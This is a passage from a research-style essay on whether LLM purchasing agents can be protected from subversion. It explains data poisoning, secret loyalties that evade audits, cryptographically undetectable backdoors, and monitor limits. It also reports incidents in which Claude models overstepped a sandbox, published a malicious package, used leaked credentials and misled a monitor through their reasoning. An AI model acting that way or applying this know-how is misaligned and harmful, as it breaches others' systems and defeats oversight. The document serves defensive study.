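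*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* applies a stricter standard of independence. Two distinct trusted sources, such as an internal registry and a bank's confirmation, must support an item in memory. Repeated copies of a claim don't count, and neither does the agent's own summary of a web page. Without that support, the user must approve the specific action.

In tests on eight models, attacks caused a harmful action 31.2% of the time without a defence, and never in 4,032 trials with this defence. Without the route for independent confirmation, still no attacks succeeded, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. The defence isn't designed to stop text that only biases an answer, and such bias remained high under every defence in the study.

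### The five purchases

The table compares three ways to apply Clark and Wilson's rules. In the first, the language model is the transformation procedure. In the other two, the model only proposes payments, and a conventional program checks them.

| Case | Model is the procedure | Program checks the payee, account and amount | Program also works out the best supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked payment | Flag | Flag | Flag |
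| Tilted comparison | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Poisoned model | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Honest mistake | Flag | Pass | Flag, but not separated |
| Honest price cut | Flag | Pass | Pass |

When the model is the procedure, it can't be certified under C5, so E1 blocks every payment it tries to make, including a correct payment to A. The flags in that column therefore result from the agent's lack of certification and provide no information about any particular purchase.

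A program that works out the best supplier gives the right verdict in four of the five cases if it has B's current price and an exact ranking rule. The company hasn't supplied such a rule. Even with one, the program can't distinguish the honest mistake from the tilted comparison, because Clark and Wilson defined validity as a property of the records, and the two proposals to pay B are identical.

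The log that C4 requires could help an investigator tell them apart. If the log includes the brochures and the model's exact version and settings, the investigator could rerun the comparison with neutral wording in B's brochure and see whether the choice changes. But C4 requires only enough information to reconstruct what happened, and none of the nine rules defines which influences on a choice are illegitimate.

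## Can a language model itself be certified as not subverted in training?

A conventional payment program can protect the company's ledger even if an attacker has poisoned the model, but it can't protect the choice between A, B and C if the company leaves that to the model. To rely on the choice, the company would want evidence that nobody had trained the model to favour B.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour. It distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it advance the attacker's interests. The simplest kind of subversion is a systematic bias, such as preferring B in every comparison. A backdoor is hidden behaviour activated by a trigger. For example, the model might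 prefer B only when a brochure contains a certain phrase. A secret loyalty is a trained disposition to serve someone's interests that needs no specific trigger. A model loyal to B might also play down B's late deliveries or suggest a larger order, even if nobody had trained it to do either.

The boundaries between these are gradual. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* places loyalties on two scales, based on how many situations trigger the behaviour and how freely the model chooses what to do. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the loyalty must also be undisclosed, so a shopping assistant that openly prefers its maker's products doesn't have a secret loyalty. The same paper mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A model with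 a secret loyalty might do the same, but the behaviour alone doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a similar problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns source code into a runnable program. Thompson's doctored compiler added a secret way in whenever it compiled the login program, and added its own doctoring whenever it compiled a new compiler. He could then delete the tampering from the source code, and it would still survive in every later version. Language models could pass on a loyalty similarly, because developers increasingly train new models on text that older models wrote. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments on subliminal learning, in which one model picked up a trait from another's output even though the output was unrelated to the trait. This works only if both models derive from the same base model.

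### How little poison it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Most of these documents contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

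The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Favouring one supplier in an otherwise sensible comparison is subtler than producing gibberish, which is easy to teach and to measure. Souly and colleagues also tested these models before the further training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment on a partly trained model, they planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, and it slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. But when they poisoned the fine-tuning of an existing assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

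Filtering the data gives only limited protection. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker has to plant 250,000 to get 250 through. At the average document length in the study, that is about 420 million tokens. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation with shorter documents for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, and 420 million is about 0.0004% of that. This assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model hundreds of times larger than any in the study, which nobody has tested. Some poison is also very hard to recognise. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, a language model that was told exactly how the attack worked still failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

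Poisoning through public data has happened outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that this let users bypass the model's safety guardrails.

### Planting and finding a loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. Each model learned to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action that would benefit the politician, and to behave normally otherwise. The models encouraged such action in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

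The loyalty took far more training data than a simple backdoor. In the same set-up, a backdoor in which a fixed phrase triggered a fixed sentence worked every time after 896 training examples, while the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations. We therefore can't assume that 250 documents could plant a loyalty.

Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of getting the models to reveal the loyalty, such as asking directly or supplying the beginning of an answer for the model to continue. None worked unless the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation triggered the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician, the best success rate was 17%. They measured each rate on only 30 responses and didn't try methods that examine the model's internal workings. The purchasing company would have one advantage over these auditors,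 since it has only three suppliers to suspect.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning 100 conversations from each training set were. When 12.5% of the set was poisoned, five of the seven conversations rated most concerning were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three rated most concerning was. Finding one poisoned conversation could prompt an investigation, but poison like that in Phantom Transfer might not stand out at all.

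In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing more broadly by training 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An investigating model then made ten guesses about each model's hidden behaviour. Its guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of runs when it used ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% when it used the best tool, which had an auxiliary model write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue. Against the most resistant type of model, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models, but never as much as the best prompting tools.

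These rates are little help in judging whether a model that passes an audit is clean. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that their narrow training may have left clearer traces than a behaviour that emerges more diffusely would. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) similarly questions whether tools that help auditors find planted behaviours would help them find naturally occurring ones.

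Detecting subversion can also depend on what auditors have access to. The Foundation for American Innovation's *secret loyalties in government ai* describes an auditing game in which auditors found a planted goal only when they had the model's weights and training data. A company that pays to use a model over the internet usually has neither.

### Searching for a trigger

If the poison is a backdoor, an auditor can look for the trigger. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner samples text from a model, assuming the model has memorised some of its poisoned training examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Less rigid triggers may be harder for this method to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched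 Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 samples from a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one was related to that trigger.

A trigger can sometimes be found without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used a statistic computed from the weights alone to pick out one of the trigger's tokens from the whole vocabulary. But the method recovered the trigger from none of 16 models when Khilar simulated an attacker who adapted the training to evade it.

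Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, can also help remove a behaviour that someone has already noticed. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) isolated three planted objectives in two models and suppressed them completely in its tests. One objective, promoting an invented dessert brand, is similar to favouring a laptop supplier. But the method started from answers that already displayed the objective, so the company would first have to catch its agent favouring B.

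### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors might find more backdoors, but only up to a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model to approve or reject loans. The firm wants to keep a secret way of getting any application approved.

Their first construction uses a digital signature, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The firm treats one part of each application, z, as a possible signature on the rest, m. For example, z might be hidden in the last digits of the loan amount. The firm then adds a signature check to the honest model h:

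- if z is a valid signature on m, return the answer the firm wants
- otherwise, return h(m, z).

The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the two models differ, so it can run as many tests as it likes without noticing the backdoor. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. However, it does not hide the signature check from someone who examines the model's weights.

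The second construction is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a classifier with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign(Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)))

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random from a normal distribution and learns only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest firm draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks normal, but for a secret vector k, every product ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an application shifts each cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. The sum also changes sign, so a rejection becomes an approval.

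The bank would have to solve lattice problems to tell the two distributions apart. These problems are presumed to be hard, and post-quantum cryptography also relies on that presumption. The firm tampers only with the random numbers, so it can still follow the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

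### Why this doesn't make every backdoor undetectable

The theorems rule out an efficient test that reliably separates clean models from backdoored ones in every case. A test can still catch many backdoors, as Microsoft's scanner did.

The second construction also doesn't directly apply to a purchasing agent. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the construction's proof needs a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution, a condition that pre-trained models don't meet. Later researchers extended the idea to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, but this remains impractical.

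In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) construct a backdoor for deep networks. With suitable settings, even a detector with unlimited computing power can do almost no better than guess whether a model is backdoored or honest. However, the network must have a random first layer that training never changes, whereas language models normally learn theirs. This backdoor also has a different effect, letting its owner find very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues add that the 2022 lattice-based backdoor gave its owner no real advantage, since someone without the key could efficiently find stronger manipulations.

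In all these constructions the attacker trains the model or chooses its random numbers. B is weaker if it can only plant text on the web. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that someone with full access to the model could probably detect backdoors planted by data poisoning.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker with a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers, where the rule enters training only through the labels on m examples. It proves that if training installs the backdoor successfully, the same training procedure can learn the rule from m examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could repeat the procedure and obtain a working copy of the rule, so the rule can't be cryptographically hard to reconstruct. But the defender needs examples of triggers, which a company that has never seen the backdoor in action won't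 have. The theorem also doesn't show that defenders can detect or remove the backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Washing your hands removes germs whether or not you can see them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this comparison to explain how a defender might disable a backdoor without detecting it. They build on an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, choose a random number u and calculate

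P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u))

The two uses of u cancel out, so the result is correct if all three calls are correct, which happens about 0.85³, or 61%, of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely. This works without identifying which inputs P gets wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for learned models. One applies when the correct answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a safe answer for an input, their procedure picks random pairs of other inputs that lie on a straight line with it. It runs the model on each pair, extrapolates from the two outputs to the original input, and takes the median result. The procedure gives nearly the same answer for any sufficiently accurate model, backdoored or not.

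The user can check the model's average accuracy on random samples, but only by assuming that the correct answers have a suitable structure. The proofs cover functions close to linear or polynomial ones, and a class that includes shallow decision trees. If the company scored suppliers by a weighted sum of price, delivery time and warranty length, the linear method might apply, but the company could then calculate the score in a spreadsheet without a language model. Nobody has identified a comparable structure for judging three prose brochures.

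### What a certificate could cover

A developer could certify where a model came from. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the source of all training data, storing the data so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, and requiring several people to approve each release. They also recommend comparing a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the running model's weights with that of the approved version. This would reveal whether someone had swapped in a poisoned model after approval, but the hashes would match if the approved model was already poisoned. Likewise, a record of a web page's address doesn't show that B planted the text on it, though it would help an investigator who later suspected B.

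Checking the training run is harder, because repeating it usually produces different weights. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that a provider ran the agreed algorithm, but the client would also have to supply or verify the random numbers. Even a correctly executed run would produce a poisoned model if the data were poisoned. Dependability engineers would call the poisoning a development fault, meaning a fault that enters a system before it goes into use.

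A tester could instead certify how the model behaves on a stated range of inputs. The company could take many real brochures, swap the suppliers' names, and see whether the model's choice follows the offer or the name. Lamerton and Roger similarly replaced their politician with four others to confirm whom the model favoured. If a model wrongly favours B in 5% of comparisons, 100 random tests have a 99.4% chance of including at least one such case. But random tests will probably miss favouritism that depends on a rare trigger phrase, so such a certificate would still not meet Clark and Wilson's rule C5.

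The name-swap test also can't establish why a model prefers B. The model might have learned the preference from poisoned data or from honest reviewers who liked B's laptops. The company may want to correct the bias either way, but it would need evidence from the training data before accusing B of poisoning the model.

Banerjee and Aarne also recommend safeguards for models that nobody can certify, such as restricting what they may do and monitoring them in use. They suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check each other's work. If the models disagreed about the best laptop supplier, the company could ask a person to decide. But developers collect much of their training data from the same public web, so text that B planted there could end up in more than one model's training data.

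## Where do subverted outputs fall in the dependability taxonomy?

To a dependability engineer, a model that favours B because of planted training text and a model that makes arithmetic errors are both faulty parts, and the company needs protection from both. Engineers began work on a shared vocabulary for such problems in 1980, and by 1992 it covered deliberate attacks as well as accidents. In 2004, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, combined dependability and security in a single scheme.

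### How a fault becomes a failure

The taxonomy starts with a system's function, which is what its owners intend it to do. Correct service is behaviour that carries out this function, and a failure occurs when the service users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is whatever investigators judge or suppose caused the error.

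In the honest mistake, the model's unreliable arithmetic is a fault that stays dormant until somebody asks for a comparison. It then produces an error, a wrong total in the agent's table, which leads to a failure when the agent pays B. If someone had corrected the total before the payment, the error would not have led to a failure.

An external fault usually needs a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that allows it to do harm. In the hijacked payment, the external fault is the planted text, and the vulnerability is the model's tendency to obey text that it should only read. Failures can also spread from one system to the next, because an agent's failure is an external fault for any system that relies on the agent.

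Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". They define trust as accepted dependence, which may be unthinking or even unwilling. A company that gives its agent a payment account therefore trusts the agent, whether or not it has good reason to. Their alternative definition gives a criterion for dependability, which is that a system avoids failures that are more frequent or severe than is acceptable.

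Dependability has five attributes. Availability is readiness for correct service, and reliability is continuity of correct service. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences, integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, and maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and changes. Security combines availability and integrity with confidentiality, where "improper" means "unauthorised".

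### Sorting the five purchases

The taxonomy classifies faults from eight viewpoints. The last column applies them to B's wording in the tilted comparison.

| Viewpoint | Classes | B's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | Development or operation | Operation |
| System boundary | Internal or external | External |
| Cause | Natural or human-made | Human-made |
| Dimension | Hardware or software | Software |
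| Objective | Malicious or non-malicious | Malicious |
| Intent | Deliberate or non-deliberate | Not applied to malicious faults |
| Capability | Accident or incompetence | Not applied to malicious faults |
| Persistence | Permanent or transient | Transient, unless the agent stores it in memory |

Eight viewpoints with two classes each give 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Many make no sense, since a natural fault such as radiation damage has no objective or intent. Avižienis and colleagues judged 31 combinations likely.

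The dependability taxonomy classifies failures from four viewpoints. Domain is what went wrong, such as the content of the service or its timing. Detectability is whether the system signals the failure to its users. Consistency is whether all users see the same incorrect service. Consequences are how severe the failure's effects are, from minor to catastrophic.

| Case | Fault | Error | Failure |
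|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked payment | Malicious, external, in operation: the planted instruction | The attacker's account number in the proposed payment | Content, unsignalled |
| Tilted comparison | Malicious, external, in operation: B's wording | Too much weight on B | Content, unsignalled |
| Poisoned model | Malicious, internal, from development: the planted preference | Too much weight on B | Content, unsignalled |
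| Honest mistake | Non-malicious, internal, from development: unreliable arithmetic | A wrong total | Content, unsignalled |
| Honest price cut | None | None | None |

The table classifies all five cases as required. It flags the subverted purchases, distinguishes the honest mistake by its fault, and does not flag the price cut. But we could fill it in correctly only because we already knew the story behind each purchase. The taxonomy provides categories for recording judgments about faults and failures but no test for making them, so someone who had only the brochures and the payment would have no basis for writing "malicious" in the second row, or even for deciding that the payment was a failure.

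### What the taxonomy adds

Placing subverted outputs in the taxonomy is still useful. The monitors in FIDES and Progent check whether a payment broke a rule, so they don't flag a permitted payment to B. The taxonomy classifies that payment as a content failure, because the company wanted the best supplier and didn't get it. Avižienis and colleagues treat a security policy as a partial specification, so if something goes wrong even though the system followed its policy, the policy may have been inadequate.

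Avižienis and colleagues also accept that a service can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable to its users, which reveals a fault in the specification. They accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise a failure only from its consequences. The company's incomplete criteria for choosing a supplier could be a specification fault of this kind.

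Because the taxonomy starts from the service, it also doesn't classify the price cut as a fault. Noninterference and Biba's rules apply to any influence from B's page, whether or not the page is honest. In the taxonomy, a fault must cause an error or be capable of causing one, and an agent that responds to a real price cut is working correctly.

### Whom the output serves

The four failure viewpoints don't include who benefits, so the tilted comparison and the honest mistake count as the same failure. Malice appears only in the classification of the fault. Subversion is a relation between the cause and the result, but the taxonomy classifies the two separately. Engineers have a good reason to separate them, since one failure can have many possible causes and users need protection from them all.

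Suppose B's wording backfires and the agent pays C. The fault is still malicious and the failure is still one of content, so the table entry would be the same as for the tilted comparison, even though the output doesn't serve B. A column for the beneficiary would distinguish these two cases, but B also benefits from the honest mistake. A record of subversion would have to show that the failure served the goal of whoever introduced the fault.

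As a failure spreads, its malicious origin can also go unrecorded. If a second company's agent relies on the tilted comparison, it receives an external fault from the first company's agent. The first company meant no harm, so an investigator who traces the fault back only one step would record an accident.

Integrity seems the most relevant attribute, but it fits the tilted comparison badly. B altered no stored record, program or model weight. B's text did change the state of the agent's computation, which the taxonomy counts as part of the system's state, but so did A's and C's brochures, and the company authorised the agent to read all three. B's change looks improper only because the outcome was bad.

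B's motive also fits the taxonomy awkwardly, because steering a judgement isn't among the goals it lists for malicious faults. The taxonomy defines these faults by an aim to alter how the system functions, and lists three goals: to disrupt service, to obtain confidential information, or to modify the system improperly. B wants the agent to keep working, has no interest in the company's secrets, and leaves the system as it was.

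### Harm without an attacker

The incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) show how the taxonomy handles harm that no outsider planned. During security exercises, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside evaluation partner's environment left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, then used credentials leaked from one of the machines that installed it to enter a security company's database.

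The taxonomy handles part of this well. It has a class for configuration faults, and Avižienis and colleagues note that investigators often trace a failure to several faults that existed together. Here the misconfiguration exposed weaknesses that were already in the models. Anthropic identifies two: biased reasoning, which led the models to explain away evidence, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

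The error in the model's state is harder to identify. A false belief is the obvious candidate, since Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated. Anthropic tested this by rerunning the model from just before it committed to its plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but it still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time. Telling it flatly that the host was live stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Correcting the stated belief was therefore not enough unless the correction left no room for doubt.

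Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it identified a decision that probably made it worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that rewarded the model for stopping at legitimate obstacles and one without. Employees found the version without the exercises more usable, and Anthropic released it after its tests showed only a small drop in alignment. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. That decision matches what Avižienis and colleagues call a deliberate, non-malicious development fault. Such faults typically result from trade-offs made for performance or ease of use, and people often recognise them only after the system has misbehaved.

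From the security company's side, its database suffered an intrusion, which the taxonomy classes as a malicious fault. But the taxonomy defines malice by the objectives of the humans involved, and no human wanted anyone to break into that database. Anthropic also found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. The outputs were harmful but not subverted, because they served no adversary.

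### A goal that nobody chose

Training might also give a model an objective that neither its developers nor an attacker intended. This fault would have to be classed as human-made, since developers chose the training, and non-malicious, since they meant no harm. Avižienis and colleagues reserve the natural class for physical processes that damage hardware without human involvement. A model that secretly worked against its principal would therefore fall under non-malicious human-made faults, the same broad class as a model with a rounding bug.

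That classification is accurate about the developers but misleading about the danger. A model with its own objective might behave well whenever it recognised a test, which a rounding bug can't do. Engineers could get round this by defining the system as only the monitor and the tools. The model would then be outside the system and could count as an intruder, since the taxonomy allows intruders to be other systems as well as humans. The monitor's designers could plan for a hostile model without deciding whose hostility it was. Avižienis and colleagues expected trouble of this kind, and named HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as an example of the unexpected properties that might one day force changes to their taxonomy.

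### Sorting attacks by the attacker's aim

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal, which can be to disrupt availability, violate integrity, compromise privacy or enable misuse. They also record the stage of the system's life at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's capabilities and knowledge.

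In their account, an integrity violation forces a system to perform badly against its intended objectives and "produce output that aligns with the attacker's objective". This closely matches the definition of a subverted output and is far from the older idea of integrity as unaltered data. It covers the hijacked payment, the tilted comparison and the poisoned model. The price cut is not a violation because the agent still meets the company's objective, even though the output also suits B.

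The match is weaker for techniques. When Vassilev and colleagues discuss outside text that sways a generative model, they mostly do so under indirect prompt injection, and their examples include recommendations for fraudulent products. The tilted comparison contains no injected instruction. It may be closest to evasion, a class they use for predictive models, in which an attacker adjusts an input until the model misclassifies it.

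The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues also classifies attacks rather than outputs. It assumes an attacker with a known aim, so it can't help a company work out whether a payment to B resulted from an attack. It explicitly leaves out failures that occur without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, so it covers neither the honest mistake nor Anthropic's four incidents, which had no attacker. It complements the dependability taxonomy, because it records the attacker's aim while the dependability taxonomy covers every kind of failure, but a company would need to understand the case before it could use either.

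### Redundancy and shared mistakes

Dependability engineers can often protect users without understanding each fault. They run the same computation through several channels and compare the results. If three channels each err independently with probability p, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3p² − 2p³

With p = 10%, this is 2.8%. If all three always err together, it stays at 10%.

Avižienis and colleagues stress that such protection depends on the channels failing independently. Identical copies can work for hardware because physical parts tend to wear out at different times, but copies of a program share its bugs, so engineers commission separate designs instead. When one cause produces similar errors in several channels, the result is a common-mode failure, which comparing the channels does not detect.

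In Anthropic's assessment, a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the remaining messages, tool calls and results, it flagged about 50%. This shows that a second channel isn't independent of the first if it reads the first channel's explanation.

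Choosing models from different developers still leaves overlapping errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even after accounting for shared developers and architectures.

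Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are tempting to any reader. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this by estimating how attractive each wrong answer was to the other models in their study. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs still failed together more than chance would predict. They also used a compression program to measure how much structure two models' ordinary writing shared. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, excess shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. A company could use such a measure to choose a group of models, although Tieman and Markou haven't tested whether that would make the group more reliable.

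Correlation quickly limits what extra models can contribute. If n estimates have errors with an average correlation r, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between different small models that estimated rough quantities. Thirty answers were therefore worth only 1.65 independent answers.

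Voting can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority didn't always choose it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong together on about 3% of questions. That is far more than the correlations between pairs of models would suggest, and the excess remained when only one model from each provider was included. The estimate rests on few cases (16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in another).

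The evidence is mixed. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between the errors of Claude and Gemini, but eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three agent-written programs cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which combining models gave less than half the improvement expected if their errors were independent. Different brand names are weak evidence of independence, so the company should measure how often its candidate models fail together on supplier comparisons.

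Almost all these figures describe mistakes that nobody tried to cause. B could test its brochure against several popular models and keep the wording that swayed most of them, so its attack might succeed even against a group of models that rarely make the same ordinary mistakes. A unanimous vote for B would then be poor evidence that B deserved the order.

Adding models also can't fix a fault in the specification. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out, every member of a group judges the work against a specification it didn't write and can't question. If the company hasn't decided what a longer warranty is worth, three models may agree on a trade-off the company would have rejected.

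## Why do these models not settle whether an answer is correct?

An integrity label records where data came from, which doesn't determine whether the data are true. Suppose B's website has two pages about delivery. One correctly gives nine days, and the other is out of date and gives four. Both pages get the low label because both come from B. The company's own catalogue also lists nine days, so the same true statement has a low label on B's page and a high label in the catalogue. A rule based only on labels can't accept every true statement and reject every false one, because it must treat B's two pages alike.

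The same reasoning applies to any check that uses only part of a case. Let g(x) be the part of case x that the check uses. If g(x) = g(y), the check must return the same verdict on x and y, so if x is correct and y is incorrect, one verdict is wrong. For Biba's rules, g contains the labels and the order of reads and writes. For Clark and Wilson's rules, it contains the stored records and the proposed change. A deposit of the right amount to the right account for B has the same form whether or not A was the better choice.

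A payment program that also works out the best supplier can determine whether its choice is correct, but only because someone has defined a correct choice in its ranking rule. Clarkson and Schneider's suppression measure can likewise determine whether an output is correct because it compares the output with what a specification requires.

Labels are still useful evidence. If the catalogue is right 99% of the time and suppliers' websites 90%, the agent should prefer the catalogue. But those rates describe ordinary use, and an adversary chooses what to misstate. B can be accurate about everything except the point that decides the sale. The company could instead label each statement separately and give the high label only to statements someone has verified. This is called endorsement, and it makes the label only as reliable as the verification.

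### What Rice's theorem adds

Researchers have used Rice's theorem, a 1950s result about the limits of computation, to argue that no guardrail can be perfect. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do when they run, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

Suppose a checker could decide for every program whether it ever sends money to a thief. Given any program M, we could write a second program that runs M with M's actions blocked and pays the thief if and only if M finishes. Checking the second program would therefore decide whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

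*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) applies such results to language models. Suppose a model can produce every finite string of text. Then a perfect guard, which never lets a forbidden output through and never stops a permitted one, is possible only when some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden, and is always possible in that case. If no algorithm can, every guard wrongly blocks or passes infinitely many outputs.

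The theorem still allows many kinds of checking. It rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but engineers can prove a particular program correct, as they have for an operating-system kernel. It also sets no minimum error rate for a guard in practice. If outputs have a maximum length, the set of forbidden outputs is finite, so a perfect guard exists in principle, although no single algorithm can construct it for every length. A monitor that observes each action doesn't need to predict what a program will do, because it can block an action, such as a payment to an unapproved account, when the program attempts it.

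The laptop purchase falls well within these exceptions. The agent can pay A, B or C, so a perfect guard for one purchase is a list of three payments, each marked right or wrong. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from writing that list. Amer and colleagues take the set of forbidden outputs as given and treat how to specify it as a separate question. They also point out that "deception" must be defined before anyone can use the theorem to draw a conclusion about it.

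### Requests that don't define a right answer

The lack of an exact specification is a separate problem from Rice's theorem. Most requests in ordinary language have this problem, as the laptop purchase did. A request to review a paper or summarise some emails usually specifies even less than the company's three criteria did.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) told shopping agents in a mock online shop that the buyer had no particular requirements and asked them to use their best judgement. Given the same eight fitness watches in shuffled positions, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Nobody can say which AI model erred, because the request doesn't define a best watch. Measuring errors required choices with one right answer. When one listing was slightly cheaper than otherwise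 identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

Experimenters can partly make up for the missing specification by keeping every fact relevant to the task fixed, changing only the wording, and checking whether the answer changes. If it does, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, unless both were equally good. Experimenters can therefore show that wording affected a judgement without knowing what the right judgement was.

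### Changing the answer while keeping the task

Researchers described attacks on judgement long before language-model agents existed. In 2000 Bruce Schneier distinguished semantic attacks, which target the meaning people assign to content, from attacks on hardware and software. One of his examples was a forged press release that briefly cut the share price of Emulex, a maker of networking equipment, by more than half. In 2002 George Cybenko, Annarita Giani and Paul Thompson called such attacks cognitive hacking because they change people's behaviour by changing what they perceive. In these accounts the computers might work exactly as designed while a person drew the wrong conclusion, but with an agent the system itself draws the conclusion.

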